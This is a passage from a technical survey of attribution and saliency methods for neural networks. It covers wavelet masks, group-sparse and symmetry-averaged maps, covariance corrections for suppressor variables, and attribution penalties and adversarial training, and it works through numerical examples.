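A penalty on differences between neighbours also discourages sharp edges, which photographs contain. Wavelets can be used to favour smooth areas without forbidding edges. A wavelet is a short wave that covers a limited area, so its coefficient, the amount of it in the image, describes a place and a scale. A few coarse coefficients are enough to represent smooth areas, but edges require many fine ones.

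CartoonX, the method of Kolek and colleagues, searches for a mask s over the wavelet coefficients h in place of the pixels. It minimises

E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] + λ Σ sᵢ

where Φ(x) is the network's output for the photograph, d measures the change in output, and y is the image rebuilt from the coefficients s × h + (1 − s) × v. The random noise v has the same mean and spread as the coefficients at each scale. The penalty λ makes every kept coefficient costly, so the result is a simplified picture that should still get the same answer. Any fine detail left in it is likely to matter to the network, because keeping that detail was expensive. For a photograph labelled "basketball", the player and the basket stayed sharp and the crowd became a blur.

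Kolek and colleagues compared methods on 100 random ImageNet photographs by keeping the highest-ranked coefficients and randomising the rest. CartoonX preserved the output better with fewer coefficients than the pixel-based methods did. Randomly chosen wavelet coefficients had no general advantage over randomly chosen pixels, which suggests that CartoonX did not do better simply because a wavelet coefficient carries more of a picture than a pixel does. Its main drawback is speed, since it takes about 45 seconds per image and integrated gradients takes half a second.

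The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), by Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, avoids the search. It takes the derivative of the output with respect to each wavelet coefficient z:

∂f/∂z = ∂f/∂x · ∂x/∂z

With the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, each pair of neighbouring pixels a and b has a coarse coefficient (a + b)/√2 and a fine coefficient (a − b)/√2. The derivatives combine in the same way. The raw row 1, −1, 5, −1 from the filtering example contained a true score of 4 on the third pixel and an alternating artefact. Its coarse scores are 0 and 2.83, and its fine scores are 1.41 and 4.24. The artefact adds 1.41 to each fine score and nothing to the coarse ones. The four new scores separate the gradient by scale, and one can still recover the original row from them.

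Kasmi and colleagues also compute integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in these coordinates. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the wavelet version of integrated gradients scored 0.370 on faithfulness (insertion minus deletion), while the best pixel-based method, Grad-CAM, scored 0.061. On three-dimensional medical scans the lead was smaller, at 0.098 against 0.009. On sound recordings, ordinary integrated gradients did better than either wavelet version. Some of the wavelet advantage may come from what the test deletes, because one coarse coefficient affects a whole region of a photograph.

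Both methods assume that the chosen wavelet suits the patterns the network uses. Repeating the explanation with another wavelet tests this. When Kolek and colleagues did so, most wavelets gave consistent pictures, but the Haar wavelet produced large square blocks. Someone who had tried only that wavelet might have attributed the blocks to the network. Kasmi and colleagues recommend choosing the wavelet to suit the application, so a published wavelet map should name the wavelet used.

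### Groups of pixels

Smoothness is one way to say that pixels belong together. Another is to divide the image into groups of adjacent pixels and require the map to keep or drop each group as a whole. Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, do this by changing the function whose gradient they show. They replace the class score g with its Moreau envelope:

g_ρ(x) = min over x̃ of [ g(x̃) + (1/2ρ) ‖x̃ − x‖² ]

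Computing the envelope at an image x means finding a nearby image x̃ with a lower class score, subject to a penalty on the distance between them. The gradient of the envelope is (x − x̃)/ρ, so the map shows which changes lower the score most relative to their size. For g(x) = |x| and ρ = 1, the slope of g jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while the slope of the envelope rises gradually from −0.1 at x = −0.1 to 0.1 at x = 0.1. The envelope is therefore a smoothed surrogate, like the one behind SmoothGrad, but it comes from an optimisation instead of an average.

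The group version adds a charge for each group S that changes at all:

η Σ_S ‖x̃_S − x_S‖

If g is linear with gradient v, the resulting map multiplies each group's gradient v_S by 1 − η/‖v_S‖, or by zero if that factor is negative. Suppose η = 6.5 and two groups have gradients (12, 5) and (3, 4), whose lengths are 13 and 5. The first becomes (6, 2.5) and the second becomes (0, 0). Thresholding each pixel separately by the same amount would give (5.5, 0) and (0, 0), so the pixel with a gradient of 5 stays nonzero in the group version only because the other pixel in its group has a large gradient.

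Zhang and Farnia prove that the map cannot change much when the input changes slightly. If the input moves by a distance ε, the map moves by at most

ε / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ)

where λ limits how sharply the class score can bend downwards, and ρ must be smaller than 1/λ. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the map moves by at most ε. The function −|x| has no finite λ, and a ReLU network can contain bends like that, so the guarantee may require smoothing the network with Gaussian noise first. On CIFAR-10 and two versions of ImageNet, the researchers altered images deliberately to disturb the maps, and MoreauGrad's maps changed less than those of the methods they compared it with.

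A map can be stable under attack without being accurate, and the group-sparse maps were judged by eye. The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Moving their borders by half a group and recomputing the map would show whether the surviving regions reflect the network or the grid. Another test is to change only the pixels in the groups that scored zero. If the network's output changes a lot, the map has left out something the network uses.

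### Symmetry

Some models should give the same answer when the input changes in a known way. An irregular heartbeat is irregular wherever it occurs in a recording, and a molecule is the same whatever order its atoms are listed in. A model whose output does not change under such transformations is invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that explanations of such models should respect the same symmetry. If the recording shifts, a list of concepts found in it should stay the same, while an attribution map should shift with the recording, a property called equivariance.

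To make any explanation e invariant, they average it over all the transformations g in the symmetry group G:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx)

They tried this on concept-based explanations for heart recordings and pictures of clothing. Invariance rose with the number of transformations and became perfect once the average included all of them. An attribution map needs one more step, which is to undo each transformation before averaging:

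e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ e(gx)

A row of three pixels shows why. Suppose the map gives the object's pixel a 4 and adds a spurious 1 to the first pixel, regardless of where the object is. With the object on the second pixel, the map is (1, 4, 0). Shifting the object one step to the right gives (1, 0, 4), and shifting it another step, so that it wraps around to the first pixel, gives (5, 0, 0). The plain average of the three maps is (2.33, 1.33, 1.33), which peaks on the artefact. Undoing the shifts before averaging gives (1, 4, 0), (0, 4, 1) and (0, 5, 0). Their average is (0.33, 4.33, 0.33), in which the object stands out and the artefact is spread evenly over the row.

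For symmetries that only rearrange the features, this average of gradient maps is the exact gradient of the model's average output over all transformed inputs. If the model is perfectly invariant, its average output equals its ordinary output, so averaging leaves the plain gradient map unchanged. Averaging can still help methods that introduce their own asymmetry, such as a random baseline. If the model is only roughly invariant, the averaged map explains the averaged model, which is more symmetrical than the original.

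Stable predictions do not guarantee symmetrical gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network designed to be nearly invariant to rotations and reflections, and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their symmetry. This fits the earlier finding that small ripples in a function can dominate its slope. Running the model on transformed inputs before averaging the maps shows whether its predictions are invariant. A digit classifier's prediction should change when a 6 is turned upside down, for example, because the 6 becomes a 9. If the realigned maps differ widely although the predictions agree, the average hides real differences in how the model responds.

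DAVE, the method of Wróbel and colleagues, applies the realigned average to vision transformers. It treats each layer's input-dependent multipliers as constants, which drops the term for how fast they change, and combines them across all the layers into a single set of weights W. It then averages over small rotations τ and Gaussian noise ε, and multiplies by the image:

DAVE(x) = E[τ⁻¹ W(τ(x + ε))] × x

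DAVE uses 50 samples and keeps rotations within 20°, because predictions changed little in that range. On four transformers, DAVE beat the best competing method by 1.35 to 11.92 percentage points in a test of whether the highest score falls on the object. It also put more of its total score inside the object's bounding box on three of the four, but trailed by 2.22 points on the fourth.

These tests measure location, and the part of the derivative that DAVE drops can matter. Consider the function x₁x₂, where x₁ represents an attention weight. At the input (1, 3), the output is 3. Holding x₁ constant gives x₂ a score of 3 and x₁ a score of 0, yet setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A patch that only directs attention to another patch would therefore be missing from the map, and averaging over rotations would not restore it. Covering low-scoring patches and checking the output could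 reveal such a patch. Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels in two of the transformers, starting with the lowest-scoring, and the class probability stayed higher with DAVE's ranking than with the others. Such patches are therefore probably not a large problem in those models.

### Correlations in the data

Symmetry and smoothness are no help with suppressor variables, which a model uses to cancel a disturbance in another feature. Removing them from a map requires knowledge of how the features vary together. In the earlier example, the features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the model x₁ − x₂, which recovers s, has the weights w = (1, −1). If s and d are independent and both have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the features is

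Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

and multiplying it by the weights gives

Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The suppressor's score is now zero because each entry of Σw is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, and the output here is s, which is unrelated to x₂. Haufe and colleagues introduced this transformation in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour near the input. A common way to do this, called LIME, switches random parts of the image off and records the output each time. PatternLocal then takes the training examples, weights them by their closeness to the input, and computes the linear model's output ỹ for each. The score of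 feature i is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ stabilises the estimate when few examples are close. Using ỹ instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model.

Their example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the input (3, 0, 1) its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ scores as high as x₁. If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the features' covariance matrix gives (1, 2, 0), so x₃ scores zero.

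This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, as the proof by Gjølbye and colleagues does, but weighting the examples by closeness changes them. In the two-feature example with normally distributed data, a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 turns (1, 0) into (0.4, −0.2), so half of the suppressor's relative weight returns. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the original weights. With a non-linear model, the linear fit requires a small neighbourhood but the covariances require a large one, so it is sensible to repeat PatternLocal with several widths and treat scores that change sharply with the width as unreliable.

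Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images in which the class depended on small shapes hidden in noise. Smoothing the noise created suppressors in the background. PatternLocal generally located the shapes better than ten alternatives in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated in smoothed noise, two simple edge detectors did as well or better without using the model. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the true locations of the shapes, which users normally don't know, so the results show what PatternLocal can achieve under favourable conditions.

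The method needs representative training data near each input. It also needs the images to line up, so that a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the brain in each scan. Holiday photographs rarely line up this way. Computing the scores separately on two halves of the training data, or on data from a second hospital, would show whether the covariances are stable.

Stable covariances can still mislead an audit, much as observational Shapley values can. Suppose the dataset has another feature, x₃ = s, that the model x₁ − x₂ ignores. The covariance of x₃ with the output is 1, so x₃ scores as high as x₁, while x₂, which the model does use, scores 0. Changing x₃ while holding x₁ and x₂ fixed would leave the output the same, showing that the model doesn't use x₃.

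### What the user knows

The remaining kind of knowledge belongs to the reader of the explanation. In the framework of *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, the best explanation e minimises

agg(penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E))

where the penalty measures how poor the explanation is by ordinary standards, E is the set of features the user knows about, and agg combines the two terms, for example as a weighted sum.

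The incompatibility term can be defined in two opposite ways, depending on the purpose of the explanation. It counts the features the reader doesn't know if the explanation should use the reader's own language, and the features the reader already knows if the explanation should teach something new. For a patient who understands weight and exercise, an explanation that uses those two features has an incompatibility of 0 under the first definition and 2 under the second. An explanation that uses blood sugar and carbohydrates, which the patient doesn't know, has an incompatibility of 2 under the first and 0 under the second, so the two definitions rank the explanations in opposite order.

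The paper applies the first reading to counterfactual explanations. In its diabetes example, technical advice to lower blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate gives way to advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. The cost of a changed input e is

‖x − e‖² + λ ‖x − e‖²_unknown

where the second distance counts only the features outside the user's knowledge. Suppose, in standardised units, that the prediction changes if blood sugar moves by 2 or if exercise moves by 3. The costs are 4 + 4λ and 9, so the method recommends exercise once λ exceeds 1.25.

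Both answers are true of the model because a counterfactual must change the prediction. Attribution maps have no such requirement, so a large λ could shift their scores onto familiar features that the model hardly uses. Comparing the result with the explanation at λ = 0 shows how much was given up to fit the user's knowledge. In the example, the squared distance rises from 4 to 9, which suggests that the model responds more readily to a feature the patient doesn't know about. For a doctor checking the model, that feature may be the most useful thing to report.

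## Penalising unwanted attributions during training

Unlike filters, masks and constrained searches, an attribution penalty changes the network itself, because training must keep both the prediction errors and the penalty on the attribution maps low. The main doubt is whether the network stops depending on the unwanted features or only its map changes.

### The training objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that minimise a prediction loss L(θ), which is low when the outputs match the labels. With an attribution penalty, it minimises

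L(θ) + λ Ω(Φ(θ))

where Φ(θ) stands for the attribution maps of the training examples, Ω assigns them a cost, and λ sets how much that cost matters. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that one can read the penalty as a prior probability over maps. L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels. Minimising the sum is then the same as maximising

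P(labels | θ) × exp(−λΩ)

and the second factor states how probable a map is before anyone looks at the labels. With λ = 0.5, a map that costs 9 starts out about 20 times less probable than one that costs 3, since exp(−0.5 × 6) is about 0.05. The data can overrule this preference, but only if the model with the costlier map makes the labels more than 20 times as probable.

### Marking features as irrelevant

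An early version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They cite a hospital model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the patients with asthma had received better care. An expert who knows about such a flaw can mark the features that should not matter, and training then adds the penalty

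λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Here A_nd is 1 if the expert marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The penalty only shrinks gradients on irrelevant features. It does not enlarge gradients on relevant features, because that would require knowing how large they should be, and they should be small for inputs far from the decision boundary.

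Ross and colleagues tested this on tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule instead. They needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every training step included some of them.

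In a second test, each handwritten digit had a grey square added to a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without a penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% for ordinary test digits. Penalising the gradient on the squares solved the problem. In both tests, the penalty changed the network's behaviour as well as its attribution map.

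### Expected gradients

A penalty on plain gradients can miss a feature that the model relies on. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0.25 to 0.75. The output depends entirely on this feature, but the gradient is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero too. Training can therefore lower the penalty by flattening the function around the training examples, even if the model still relies on the feature.

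Erion and colleagues close this loophole with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

The baseline x′ is drawn at random from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If 0 and 1 are equally common in the example, the feature scores 0.5 at x = 1 and −0.5 at x = 0, so a penalty would detect it. Averaging also removes the need to choose a single baseline, such as a black image.

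### Smoothness, related genes and sparsity

Experts often can't mark individual features, but they may know how the scores should relate to each other. Erion and colleagues wrote three penalties that encode such knowledge. The first, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. The map (0, 3, 0, 3) gets a penalty of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, while (0, 0, 3, 3) gets only 3. This penalty is useful if the scattered pattern is an artefact, but it is just as large if the second and fourth pixels do carry the signal.

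Penalising total variation during training can make a model much less accurate when it relies on a suppressor variable. In the earlier example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the model x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. Its attribution scores are 1 and −1, and the penalty pushes them together. If the penalty is strong enough to make them equal, the best remaining model multiplies both features by 1/17. With a variance of 1 for s and 4 for d, its squared error is 0.94, barely better than the error of 1 from always guessing the average. Blurring the map after training would not have changed the predictions.

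Dividing every score in a map by ten would also divide its total variation by ten, without making the map any smoother. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of the original. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, about doubling the number of errors, but the maps were visibly smoother, and under heavy random noise the network was more than twice as accurate as the original. A penalty a tenth as strong kept accuracy at 0.925, but the gain in robustness was small, and penalising plain gradients worked about as well. On ImageNet, one pass of further training with the penalty lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%, and another quarter of a pass with twice the weight lowered it to 67.4%. The ImageNet maps became clearer even with attribution methods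 not used in training, which suggests that the function itself had become smoother.

The second penalty is for genes that work together. It adds

W_ij (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

for each linked pair, where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of gene i and W_ij is the strength of the link in a published gene network. The third penalty favours models that use few features. It rewards a high Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The coefficient is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has the entire score.

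These two penalties can favour different attributions. For two genes with a link of strength 1, the gene penalty is 16 for the scores (4, 0) and 0 for (2, 2). The Gini coefficient is 0.5 for (4, 0) and 0 for (2, 2), so the sparsity penalty favours (4, 0). Choosing between the penalties requires knowing whether related features contribute similarly to the outcome.

Erion and colleagues used the gene penalty to predict how leukaemia cells would respond to 145 drugs, and tested the predictions on patients who were not in the training data. Across ten retrainings, the penalty improved predictions significantly. A randomly rewired gene network gave no significant improvement, so the biological content of the links mattered. The highest-scoring genes were also enriched for 155 known biological pathways, compared with two without the penalty. This second result is less informative because the penalty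 is designed to spread scores over related genes.

In 200 training runs on survival data with 118 features, each using only 100 patients, the sparsity penalty gave more accurate and sparser models than penalties on weights or plain gradients. Unlike with photographs, the penalty improved both the predictions and the maps, probably because 100 patients are too few for a model to learn which features to ignore.

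All three penalties require someone to write down the rule. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee instead learn it in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (2019). A second network predicts each gene's importance from facts about that gene, such as whether it regulates other genes, and training penalises the main network for departing from those predictions. For a protein marker of Alzheimer's disease, this reduced the squared error from 0.78 to 0.67. The error was 0.82 when they replaced the facts with random noise, so the improvement seems to depend on real information. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the standard errors were about 0.14 over five splits of the data.

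### A frequency penalty for DNA

In genomics, researchers can expect more precisely what a map should look like. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to motifs of about 6 to 20 bases, so a good map should have high scores in short unbroken stretches and low scores elsewhere. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, turned this expectation into a penalty on high frequencies in the map.

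They take the gradient at each base that is present, smooth it slightly and compute its Fourier transform. Let m̂ᵢ be the share of the total magnitude that belongs to the wave with i cycles per sequence. The penalty is

1 − Σᵢ wᵢ m̂ᵢ

with wᵢ = 1 up to a cut-off T, and above it

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + (i − T)^0.2)

The cut-off corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, six or seven bases. In a sequence of 1,000 bases, a wave seven bases long completes about 143 cycles. The weight drops from 1 to 1/2 just above the cut-off and to 1/3 at 32 cycles above it. If a map has 60% of its magnitude below the cut-off and 20% at each of those two points, the penalty is 1 − (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.067), or about 0.23. Because the shares always sum to 1, shrinking all the scores doesn't lower the penalty.

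Total variation would be a poor fit. A motif with scores of 3 on a background of 0 adds 6 to the penalty, since the scores rise by 3 and then fall by 3, and three such motifs add 18. Training would then favour models that find fewer motifs. The frequency penalty hardly depends on the number or position of motifs, as long as their edges are fairly smooth.

Tseng and colleagues used four datasets. Three recorded where proteins bind (SPI1, GATA2, and a group of Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2), and the fourth recorded which stretches of DNA are accessible in the K562 leukaemia cell line. For each dataset, they trained binary models, which predict whether a sequence contains a binding or accessible site, and profile models, which predict the strength of the signal at every base. They penalised gradients during training but evaluated the models with DeepSHAP, so any improvement had to carry over to a different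 attribution method. DeepSHAP compares a sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

The penalty made maps from different random starts more alike in all eight combinations of dataset and model type. The gains ranged from 6% to 63%, with the largest in the binary model for K562. The penalty also made models trained on 1% of the data more similar to those trained on all of it. For the SPI1 profile model, that similarity tripled, from 78 to 233 on the same scale. Greater agreement alone could mean that all the networks had learned the same smooth but wrong pattern, so the tests against known motifs matter more.

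In simulated sequences, where the researchers had placed the SPI1 motifs, the share of importance that fell on motifs rose from 0.22 to 0.66. In the real data, a program that searches maps for recurring patterns found two known Nanog motifs, ATCAA and GGAAAT, only when the model was trained with the penalty. The share of importance at the three proteins' binding sites, which a separate high-resolution experiment had located, rose from 0.69 to 0.79 for the profile model and from 0.81 to 0.83 for the binary model. One measure of overlap worsened slightly for the binary K562 model, from 0.235 to 0.229. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to secondary motifs outside the main sites that still help the prediction.

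The binary models also predicted slightly better, with gains of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points in the best of 30 runs. An ordinary penalty on large weights improved SPI1 predictions more, but it made the maps worse, lowering their overlap score from 0.595 with no penalty to 0.585. The frequency penalty raised the score to 0.616. The smoothness and sparsity penalties of Erion and colleagues matched 0.616 only at settings that made predictions worse. When tuned for prediction, they scored 0.601 and 0.597.

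In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer noted that the best models came from one or two passes through the data, whereas the standard models in the field train for dozens. Rapid overfitting may have made the unpenalised maps unusually noisy. Another reviewer warned that the method might suppress real signals in tasks with shorter motifs. Even a normal motif can contain high frequencies. If one base in its middle weakens the binding, the scores might run 3, 3, −2, 3, 3, and the penalty would discourage the network from learning that dip. The penalty assumes that motifs are short stretches, which is not always true. The correction for one-hot encoding also relies on prior knowledge about DNA inputs, but its premise that the four inputs sum to 1 has no exceptions.

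### Whether the model changes or only its map

Dembinsky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate changes in a model's behaviour from changes in its attribution map. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in one corner, a type of background, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

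The researchers compared two ways of using the outline of the clothing. Attribution constraints penalise scores outside the outline or reward maps that resemble it. Data augmentation changes the training images, mainly by adding copies that show the clothing on a plain background. To measure directly how much each network relied on the clothing and on the shortcut, the researchers tested it on images containing only one or the other. They measured the maps' faithfulness by altering pixels from highest-scoring to lowest, then in the reverse order, and comparing how quickly the prediction changed.

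| Measure | Attribution constraints | Training on the clothing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the shortcut randomised | Up to 1.6 points higher on average | Up to 4.8 points higher on average |
| Reliance on the clothing | Small, inconsistent gains | Clear gains for squares and strong background shortcuts |
| Plausibility (share of the map on the clothing) | Up to 14 points higher on average | Modest gains |
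| Faithfulness | Better for some gradient-based maps | Often worse in ResNet18 |

Different methods had the largest effects on the maps and on behaviour. The plausibility gains were larger for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which resemble the plain gradients used in training, than for methods that hide parts of the image. Training on the clothing alone worked less well for the colour tint, because the cut-out clothing is still tinted. A second form of augmentation, which trained the network to be unsure when the clothing was hidden, rarely helped.

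The small accuracy gains are, if anything, overstated, because the researchers chose each penalty weight by the model's accuracy on images with randomised shortcuts. A user without such images could not choose the weight this way.

Faithfulness can fall even when training improves the network. A network that relies on the corner square can have a perfectly faithful map, which highlights the square. If training then moves the map to the clothing faster than it changes the network's behaviour, the map becomes less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet18 with a 95% square shortcut when they combined all their training objectives. Accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved, but faithfulness fell.

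These constraints may have changed behaviour less than the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* because Dembinsky and colleagues normalise each map before penalising it. Their penalty therefore depends on the share of the scores that lies outside the clothing. If the gradients on the clothing and the square are both 1, that share is 50%. Raising the gradient on the clothing to 4 reduces it to 20%, although the network is just as sensitive to the square as before. Ross and colleagues penalise the raw gradient, so their penalty would not fall. Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty may also have been too weak in some runs, since it was up to 100 times smaller than the prediction loss. But they found that low weights already changed the maps and that higher ones added little.

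*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes its penalty without gradient maps. The method divides a photograph into 16 regions and starts from a black image. It adds one region at a time, choosing the one that most improves a score based on the network's output, until the visible regions are enough for a confident prediction. It then flips or otherwise transforms the photograph and raises the loss if the selected regions or their order change. Nobody has to mark evidence by hand. Because the penalty uses the network's predictions on partly hidden images, it is closer to training on cut-out clothing than to constraining a gradient map.

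In a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the regions chosen before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. With two older methods that align gradient-based maps, the overlap was 0.14 and 0.13. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Jiao and colleagues measured overlap with the same search they used in training. With a gradient-based attribution method, the share of the map inside the object's box rose only from 0.740 to 0.750.

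Changes in accuracy are better evidence about behaviour. On cropped, rotated, warped and shrunken photographs, average accuracy rose by 0.55 points for ResNet50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points. The gain was larger on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings. The transformer reached 40.9% there, compared with 36.6% after the same kind of further training without a penalty. One of the older map-aligning methods reached 39.1%, so penalties on gradient-based maps can change behaviour too.

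A penalty can also target concepts inside the network instead of pixels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained with such a penalty reached ceiling accuracy even on the hardest group of bird photographs, although the background always matched the type of bird in its training data.

Each of these results answers the objection only for the case tested. A penalty can change which features a network relies on, but a better-looking attribution map is poor evidence that it has. The evidence has to come from the network's predictions on inputs where the penalised feature is missing or misleading.

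### Choosing the penalty weight

Ross and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the penalty and the prediction loss similar in size, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments. Tseng and colleagues followed the same rule and used 1 for their binary models. The value of λ means little without the penalty's formula, because it depends on the units of the map and on any normalisation.

Increasing the penalty's weight does not always improve the maps. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measures whether the signs of the scores are informative and reports 48.7% for a ResNet18 without a penalty, 74.0% with λ = 0.1 and 41.8% with λ = 1. In a vision transformer, a strong penalty left the model accurate but without usable attributions. Jiao and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 raised the overlap from 0.14 to 0.29, and that a weight 100 times larger raised it only to 0.34.

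It therefore makes sense to try several values of the penalty weight λ, including zero, and to plot accuracy and map quality for each. The data used to choose λ should be separate from the final test data. Erion and colleagues chose λ for their image networks by test accuracy, which makes the reported trade-off look somewhat better than a new user should expect. If the aim is to remove a shortcut, accuracy on ordinary validation data is misleading, because a network that still uses the shortcut will score well.

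### Computing cost

A penalty on gradients adds more computation to each training step, because the computer must differentiate the output with respect to the input and then differentiate the resulting penalty with respect to the weights. Integrated gradients multiplies this computation by the number of points on the path. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) cites an earlier report of training that took 30 times as long.

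Expected gradients can use a single random baseline and a single point per training step, on the theory that errors cancel over many steps. Errors that cancel in the scores may not cancel in the penalty, however. In the example with a feature of 0 or 1, a single draw at x = 1 gives a score of 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct 0.5, whose square is 0.25, but the average of the squared draws is 1. A squared penalty would therefore increase with the randomness of the estimate as well as with the score. This may be one reason why expected gradients needed about 32 baselines per step to match Hesse and colleagues' method in the survival task.

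That method removes the constant terms, or biases, from every layer of a ReLU network. Doubling the input then doubles the output, so the gradient stays the same along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline becomes simply

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which takes one backward pass. For f = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the scores are 2 and −1, and they add up to the output of 1. Removing the biases lowered the top-five accuracy of ResNet50 on ImageNet from 92.6% to 91.1%, and that of VGG16 from 90.4% to 90.3%. By the researchers' measurements, training ResNet50 with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long. The shortcut does fix the baseline at zero, so a feature with the value 0 always scores 0 and the penalty cannot detect any reliance on it.

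Jiao and colleagues limit the extra computation by applying their penalty only at every twentieth training step. One pass through ImageNet took 5.4 hours, compared with 2.6 without the penalty, and used 38.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 33.7. An older method that penalises gradient-based maps took just as long but needed 64.2 gigabytes.

Some training methods, including adversarial training, make attribution maps more stable without computing an explicit penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares explicit and implicit ways of limiting a network's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes. The implicit method made maps about as robust to small input changes as the explicit one did, with roughly a quarter of the training computation.

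## Adversarial training and model designs that give cleaner gradients

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. It also tends to make plain gradient maps sparser and less noisy, although its objective doesn't include the maps. Other researchers get readable maps by redesigning the network's layers. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation is a small change of this kind.

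### Why adversarial training shapes the gradient

In each training step, the computer searches for the small change δ to the input that most increases the prediction loss L, and then trains the network on the altered input. Training therefore looks for the weights that minimise

E[ max L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where ε is the bound on the change and ‖δ‖ is some measure of its size. A quick version of the search uses a single gradient, while projected gradient descent improves δ over several steps.

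For a small change, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each feature may move by up to ε, the worst change moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, written ε‖g‖₁. If the bound applies to the total length of the change, the worst δ points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the length of the gradient, ε‖g‖₂. For any measure of size, the worst rise is ε times a matching measure of the gradient, its dual norm.

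| Gradient | Each feature may move by 0.1 | Total length of the change at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 | 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.1 × (5 + 0) = 0.5 | 0.1 × √(25 + 0) = 0.5 |

To first order, adversarial training implicitly adds an attribution penalty to the loss. When the perturbation to each feature is bounded, the gradient (5, 0) incurs a smaller penalty than (3, 4), so training favours sparse maps. Bounding the perturbation's total length instead penalizes both gradients equally.

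The derivation explains a tendency but does not predict exact maps. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the approximation can be wrong by up to λr²/2, where r is the length of δ. Changing each of a photograph's 150,528 features by 0.01 makes r about 3.9, so the error can be as large as about 7.5λ.

The penalty also applies to the gradient of the loss, but a map usually shows the gradient of the class score. When a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is 1% as large as the score gradient. To first order, the penalty therefore has little effect on images the network already classifies confidently.

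### Choosing the structure of the map

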